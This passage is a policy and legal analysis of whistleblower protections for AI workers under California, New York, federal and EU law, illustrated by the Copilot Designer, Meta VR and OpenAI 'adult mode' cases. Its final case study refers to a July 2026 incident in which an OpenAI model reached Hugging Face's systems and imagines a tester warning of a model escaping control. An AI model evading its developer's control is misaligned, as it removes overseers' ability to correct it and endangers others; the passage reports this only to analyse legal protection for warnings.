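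Unlike SB 53, Section 740 generally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before they go to the government. The New York law makes exceptions for an imminent and serious danger, a likely cover-up, and conduct that could endanger a child, so someone reporting a harmful chatbot that teenagers use could probably go straight to the authorities. However, a court may order an employee who brings a baseless claim to pay the employer's legal fees, which could frighten employees with valid claims.

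In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says workers can report anonymously through the office's whistleblower portal. James will be able to sue companies that violate the RAISE Act, and can already enforce laws on data security, fraud and hacking. In November she set up a unit to deal with harms from AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

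Any worker with inside knowledge can respond to the appeal, but not everyone who uses the portal has the same legal protection. An engineer in San Francisco who was fired for using it would probably have to rely on California law, which would not protect them if they had reported a lawful danger below SB 53's threshold. James's office could also do less about such a report, since the powers it describes mostly concern illegal conduct.

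### Is "substantial and specific danger" too vague?

Federal employees have used this standard for more than three decades, and courts have partly defined it, although the trade groups that opposed SB 53 called similar wording subjective. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe.

The government fired Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, after she told The Washington Post in 2003 that the force had too few officers and that accidents had increased on a thinly patrolled parkway near the capital. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, and agreed with Chambers that her warnings disclosed a danger to public safety. Road accidents of that kind would fall far below SB 53's threshold.

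The same test would exclude many complaints about AI. Gantt's employee would have a good case with records showing that users were having psychotic episodes after long conversations with the chatbot, but an employee who simply thought that chatbots made people lonely would not. Someone who feared that a future model might escape human control could also have trouble, because the likelihood and timing of such an enormous harm would be hard to establish. A danger standard is therefore broader than SB 53 mainly for smaller harms that are already happening or about to happen.

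The word "public" in section 740, New York's whistleblower law, leaves some uncertainty about whether the law covers harm to only a few people. The old version required harm to the public at large rather than to an individual or a group, according to the law firm Proskauer. The current version still refers to public health or safety, so a company might argue that a chatbot that harmed a few vulnerable users was not a public danger. The Institute for Law & AI reads the law more broadly, as covering significant harm to even one person. A product available to millions also seems like a public danger even if it hurts only a few of them. A report about a faulty robot in a single factory might be harder to bring under the law.

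### Europe's longer list of violations

The EU ties protection for AI whistleblowers to breaches of its AI Act rather than to a general danger standard. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the Act has applied the 2019 EU Whistleblower Directive to those breaches. The directive covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers as well as employees. Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that under the directive, authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch think deadlines matter because people who expect the authorities to do nothing are unlikely to come forward.

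Many of the violations a worker can report under the Act are unrelated to mass casualties. Since February 2025, the Act has banned companies from using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans some forms of social scoring and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. For high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, the Act requires developers to examine their training data for possible bias. An employee who reported that the company had skipped this step would not have to prove that the program discriminated against anyone.

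However, a company does not breach the Act by ignoring that duty before it takes effect. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not delay the bans on emotion recognition and social scoring.

Article 87 generally does not cover a danger that breaks no rule. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to public health and safety. A company that released a model able to help make biological weapons, with safeguards that its own staff considered useless, would probably breach that duty. The tester who had no violation to report in the United States might therefore have one in Europe. The Act excludes systems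 used only for military purposes, so a danger in one of them would not breach it.

The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, several months before Article 87 applied. Ganz and Koch advised the office on the tool. People outside Europe can benefit if their reports lead to enforcement, but the directive may do little to protect an engineer in California from an American employer.

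### Bias, working conditions and energy bills

The whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg argue in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that AI's risks are "far broader than critical safety incidents". They mention bias in hiring, the energy costs of data centres, and damage to children's mental health and education. SB 53 covers almost none of these harms.

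Their preferred remedy is S. 1792, which would cover only some of these harms. Biased hiring often violates federal law, so employees could report it as a violation. Good evidence that a product harms children's mental health would probably meet the danger standard. But higher electricity bills and worse school results are not dangers to health or safety, so S. 1792 would not protect someone who reports them if the company is acting legally.

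A legislature could go further by following British law, which since 1998 has protected workers who report crimes, other breaches of legal duty, damage to the environment, or danger to any individual's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. A similar rule in the United States could protect someone who reported a data centre's lawful pollution, though it still would not cover reports of an unfair but legal program.

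The best reason to protect reports of everyday harms is that the people affected often can't discover them. A rejected job applicant doesn't know how a hiring program ranked everyone else, but an engineer with access to the data can find out. If the engineer has to wait for a clear violation before reporting it, thousands more people may lose jobs unfairly. But "serious harm" by itself would be much harder to apply than the danger standard. A court might have to decide whether an employee who thinks a product will put translators out of work is reporting a harm or disagreeing with the company's business. A law that named specific harms, such as discrimination or pollution, would avoid much of this problem.

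Researchers in AI ethics have done much to publicise these harms, but they don't always take a position on whistleblower law. In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors urged policymakers to focus on the exploitation of workers and the growing power of AI companies instead of hypothetical future systems. They asked for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media. Such rules would help whistleblowers indirectly, because employees could then report companies for breaking them.

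Ifeoma Ozoma, who publicly accused Pinterest of discrimination after leaving the company in 2020, helped pass California's Silenced No More Act in 2021. The act prevents employers from using certain agreements to stop workers from talking about unlawful harassment or discrimination, even in public. It does not cover lawful harms.

For people who label training data or moderate content, who a whistleblower law covers may matter more than which harms it covers. American law already protects many employees who complain together about pay and conditions, but it often doesn't protect independent contractors. Much of this work goes through outsourcing firms. S. 1792 covers contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. An AI company could therefore argue that the bill wouldn't stop it from dropping an outsourcing firm whose staff had complained.

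Gitau and colleagues raise the same problem for researchers at outside evaluation organisations. They would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and would stop developers from retaliating through that person's employer. This would help outside testers, but perhaps not a data labeller who never has access to the model.

### What the advocacy groups agree on

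In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the Senate in support of S. 1792, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. They included the whistleblower organisations The Signals Network, Psst.org and the Government Accountability Project, as well as the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights. The groups said that insiders had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and mentioned both AI models released without proper safeguards and data on harm to young people.

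Encode also signed, although it co-sponsored SB 53 and later defended the narrowing of the bill's whistleblower protections. It evidently saw no contradiction between accepting a narrow law in California and asking Congress for a broader one.

The groups support a danger standard for different reasons. Ronickher and Rothberg want the law to reach more kinds of harm. Ganz and Koch are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, and consider New York's wording the ideal way to protect people who report them. Their second choice is to keep SB 53's numerical thresholds but drop its list of causes, so that a worker who found an unexpected route to disaster could still report it. That version would cover new kinds of catastrophe, but not a case in which a user becomes psychotic after talking to a chatbot.

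Recommendations also differ on public disclosure. Ganz and Koch advised against protecting it because American law has no precedent for doing so. In the same month, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, asked Congress to protect it when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The EU directive already has a similar rule.

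## How the rules and company policies would treat real disclosures

Real disclosures are messier than lawyers' examples because a worker may report several problems to several people, and the law may protect only some of those reports. Three recent cases, and a hypothetical one suggested by an incident in July 2026, give a better idea of whom each rule would help.

Some of the people involved spoke up before SB 53 existed, and S. 1792 is still a bill, so the comparison assumes that each worker made the same report today and that Congress has passed S. 1792. SB 53's whistleblower chapter and section 1102.5 are both part of California's Labor Code, which LawAI says covers only employees whose contracts come under California law.

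### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months trying to get someone to fix Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Lina Khan, and to Microsoft's board. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Jones told Khan the tool added harmful content to innocent requests. When he typed only "car accident", some of the pictures included a sexually objectified woman. He also complained of violence, underage drinking, drug use, political bias and misuse of trademarks.

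Jones had tried other routes first. Microsoft advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the tool used, and he did. In December 2023 he posted a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He says a manager then told him that the legal department demanded that he delete it, and he reluctantly did. He also took his concerns to Senate staff and to the attorney general of Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters.

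Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he also asked for an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents, and for an adults-only rating on the app, which Microsoft offered on Android as "E for Everyone". Microsoft thanked him for his testing and said it had recommended its own "robust internal reporting channels". In the reply that O'Brien quotes, the company promised no change to the product.

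SB 53 would not protect Jones's report, even if he worked on a safety team in California, because pictures like these would not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

It is less clear whether Section 1102.5 would protect Jones. He probably couldn't use it from Washington State, but suppose he had worked in California. Most of the images he described were offensive rather than illegal. However, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the FTC can act against companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems. Jones had complained that Microsoft was marketing the tool to "Anyone. Anywhere. Any Device" despite what he had found. His best claim would therefore rest on the age rating and the marketing rather than on the images.

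S. 1792 would solve the problem of location, and the FTC would be a proper recipient of Jones's disclosure. He could make the same argument about deceptive marketing, or try to show a substantial and specific danger. Showing that danger would be hard for pictures that mostly disgusted adults, but easier if he had evidence of harm to children. In Europe he would have to connect the images to a duty in the AI Act, and it isn't obvious which one.

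The California laws and S. 1792 would not have protected the LinkedIn post even if its subject had been more dangerous, because they don't list the public as a recipient of disclosures.

### The Meta researchers

In September 2025, six current and former researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accused the company of suppressing research on harm to children. They filed disclosures with Congress, the SEC and the FTC, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represented them. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 9 September.

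Most of their evidence concerned virtual reality (VR) headsets. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, reported that 44% of VR users in one study had experienced harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research. He also said when researchers in Germany heard that underage children had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos, Meta ordered him to erase the evidence.

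Cayce Savage led research on young people in VR. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she said she could not tell senators what percentage of children suffered these harms because Meta would not let her find out. A lawyer reviewed her work and told her which research she could do.

Meta denied the allegations. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, called them "a few examples stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and said the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues at its VR division since early 2022. Meta also told The Washington Post that lawyers advised researchers but never edited results. It neither confirmed nor disputed the events in Germany, but said any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws on information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

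The researchers answered these points in writing. Savage (2025) said in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* that the team in Germany had interviewed the child's mother, who consented. Sattizahn (2025) added in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that the team had collected nothing that would identify the child. Both said lawyers had edited their reports.

The number of studies Meta approved is weak evidence of how many it ran or how fully it reported the results. Savage said Meta approved a study of how to establish users' ages but never ran it, and even a completed study may leave out the worst findings. Checking whether lawyers changed the results requires the internal records, and the six gave Congress thousands of pages along with sworn declarations.

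Very little of this was about AI. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that both witnesses had left Meta before its current push into generative AI. Senators asked about reports that Meta's chatbots could have "sensual" conversations with children, but Sattizahn said he had never worked on the chatbot team. His closest experience was with the algorithms that rank what Facebook users see. The case is a useful comparison for AI products that children use, but it is not evidence of what happens inside an AI laboratory.

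Existing law already covered much of what the researchers reported. Both witnesses accused Meta of avoiding its duties under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. An employee in California could report a suspected COPPA violation under section 1102.5, and could give the same information to a public body holding a hearing. Savage also said Meta ignored underage users because removing them would reduce the user numbers it gave shareholders. That kind of allegation may fall under the securities laws, which apply in every state. The transcript lists both witnesses as living in Chicago, so if they worked there, they might have had to rely on Illinois law instead of California's.

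Legal protection may not have saved their jobs. Senator Grassley told the hearing that Meta fired Sattizahn six months after he raised concerns about COPPA with its leadership, although a review earlier that year had rated him as exceeding expectations. In July 2026 two more of the six, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, gave up their anonymity and alleged that Meta had dismissed them for cooperating with the Senate, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). Grassley asked Meta for an explanation. If the allegations are true, these workers needed better enforcement more than a longer list of protected subjects.

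The new AI rules would have added little protection. SB 53 would not have covered the subject of the testimony, because the harm came to one child at a time and mostly did not involve a large AI model. S. 1792 and the EU's AI Act would not have covered most of the testimony either, because most of it did not involve such a model.

The answer would change if the same team had studied a chatbot. S. 1792 would treat a suspected COPPA violation in an AI product as a breach of federal law, and it would probably treat good evidence that the chatbot was sexually exploiting children as a danger. SB 53 still would not protect either disclosure.

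### The dismissal over "adult mode"

As OpenAI's vice president of product policy, Ryan Beiermeister led the team that wrote rules and safeguards for the company's products. She opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. Landymore, citing Wall Street Journal reporting in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, writes that Beiermeister also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation content were too weak and that the company could not adequately keep adult material away from teenagers.

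OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male employee and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company's system for estimating users' ages had an error rate of about 10%, and models trained on sexual content also produced scenes of illegal acts. These problems make her worries about teenagers look reasonable, but they don't establish why OpenAI fired her.

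The law might treat Beiermeister's two concerns differently. Explicit conversations between a chatbot and an adult are generally legal, so her opposition to the feature alone probably would not count under section 1102.5. A warning that the product could generate child-exploitation material comes much closer to reporting a crime, especially if the safeguards were already failing. But if she was predicting what would happen after the launch, OpenAI could argue that there was not yet a violation to report.

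S. 1792 would give her a better argument on child safety, because she could describe a danger to the public without naming an offence. OpenAI might reply that it was responding appropriately by working on age checks and delaying the launch. SB 53 would almost certainly exclude both concerns because of its single-incident rule. It is also unclear whether her job made her a covered employee. A conversation with colleagues would count as a protected disclosure only if they had the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

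Which kinds of disclosures the law protects would matter a great deal in a lawsuit over a dismissal like this one. In California, OpenAI would face a heavy burden of proof only if her report was protected. Otherwise, the court might never consider OpenAI's reasons for dismissing her. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove a dismissal like this was retaliation, and that employees who remain will notice.

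### A tester who expects a model to escape

Suppose a tester had foreseen the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems, and had warned a federal agency.

SB 53 is meant to protect workers like this tester. The tester's job is to assess serious risks, a federal authority is an approved recipient, and a model that evades its developer's control is on the statute's list. But the tester must reasonably believe that the escape could cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires, and a break-in at one company may fall far short of that. A tester who expected the model to attack hospitals would have a much stronger case than one who knew only that the test environment was insecure.

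Under section 1102.5 the tester would need a violation, such as a test that broke OpenAI's own published safety framework.

S. 1792 would probably protect the warning if the company had already had a chance to respond to the danger. The EU's AI Act probably would too, through its duty to reduce systemic risks. Merken and Scarcella note that American companies may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour they find in testing, so the government may learn of it in time only if a worker reports it.

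The table considers the subject of each report separately from the other problems. The European column assumes a worker in the EU.

| Report | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | S. 1792, if passed | EU AI Act | Problems other than subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: violent and sexual images | No | Uncertain; stronger on marketing than on images | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably worked outside California; LinkedIn post was public |
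| Meta researchers: children harmed in VR | No | Yes, for suspected COPPA violations | Mostly no | Mostly no | May have worked in Illinois |
| Beiermeister: opposition to adult mode | No | Probably not | Uncertain | Uncertain | SB 53 may not cover her job; recipients unclear |
| Beiermeister: weak child-safety safeguards | No | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain | The same |
| Hypothetical tester: model may escape | Uncertain; depends on expected damage | Only if the company broke a rule | Probably | Probably | California excludes contractors |

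### Do company policies fill the gap?

A company can promise to protect reports that the law leaves out, for example by telling every employee that they may warn a regulator about any serious danger. But outsiders can't check most of these promises. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes OpenAI as the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy by January 2026. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had not published their full policies, so outsiders couldn't fully compare what their employees may report or to whom.

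OpenAI's policy explains how employees can raise concerns, forbids retaliation, and confirms that they may report to government agencies such as the SEC. The company has also run a hotline for anonymous concerns since April 2024. However, AIWI found serious weaknesses. The promise not to retaliate may be voluntary rather than legally binding. The policy doesn't rule out OpenAI using attorney-client privilege to keep an investigation's findings out of a later lawsuit. It is also unclear how independent complaint handlers are of the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives.

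Beiermeister's case illustrates the first weakness. OpenAI forbids retaliation and says it did not retaliate. If the policy isn't binding, an employee who disagrees has to find a statute that covers the report, and whether one does is uncertain, as the table shows.

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades companies on a narrower question, whether they have said publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta scored 0 because it had disclosed no such protection. Anthropic's perfect score reflects how clearly it has made this commitment, not whether outsiders have seen the rest of its policy.

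AIWI gives no score for Microsoft. Jones's account gives little reason to trust the internal channels that Microsoft recommended, since the company had initially sent him to OpenAI. At Meta, executives' attitudes may discourage reports regardless of the policy. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in early 2025 that leaks make change less likely, and Grassley quoted those remarks to the company.

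The internal channel SB 53 requires is mainly for catastrophic risks and violations of the act. An employee worried about a lawful product that harms teenagers one at a time therefore has to rely on whatever the company has chosen to offer.

### Why people report

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why whistleblowers came forward in 30 cases, randomly sampled from public lists of notable whistleblowers and covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 87% appeared to have some moral motive, while money played a part in 27% of cases. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

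Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last one to someone outside it. Jones followed much the same path, reporting to his employer, then to OpenAI and then to regulators. A law that protects only internal reports would therefore leave many people unprotected when they later report outside the organisation.

During the debate over SB 53, Encode's Sunny Gandhi expressed the fear that broad protection would attract opportunists. The whistleblowers' moral motives count a little against that fear, but the evidence is weak. The sample contains only famous and successful whistleblowers, so it would leave out an employee who invented a danger to avoid being fired, as well as the many people who saw a problem and kept quiet. Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias and the small number of cases.

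The study helps even less in choosing between a catastrophic threshold and a danger standard. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing in the sample, at 23%, followed by safety violations at 20%. But the sample consists of cases that became well known, so these figures don't show which disclosures a particular law encouraged. To learn whether a broader law brings in more useful warnings or just more weak ones, researchers would have to compare reports under different rules, including reports that came to nothing.
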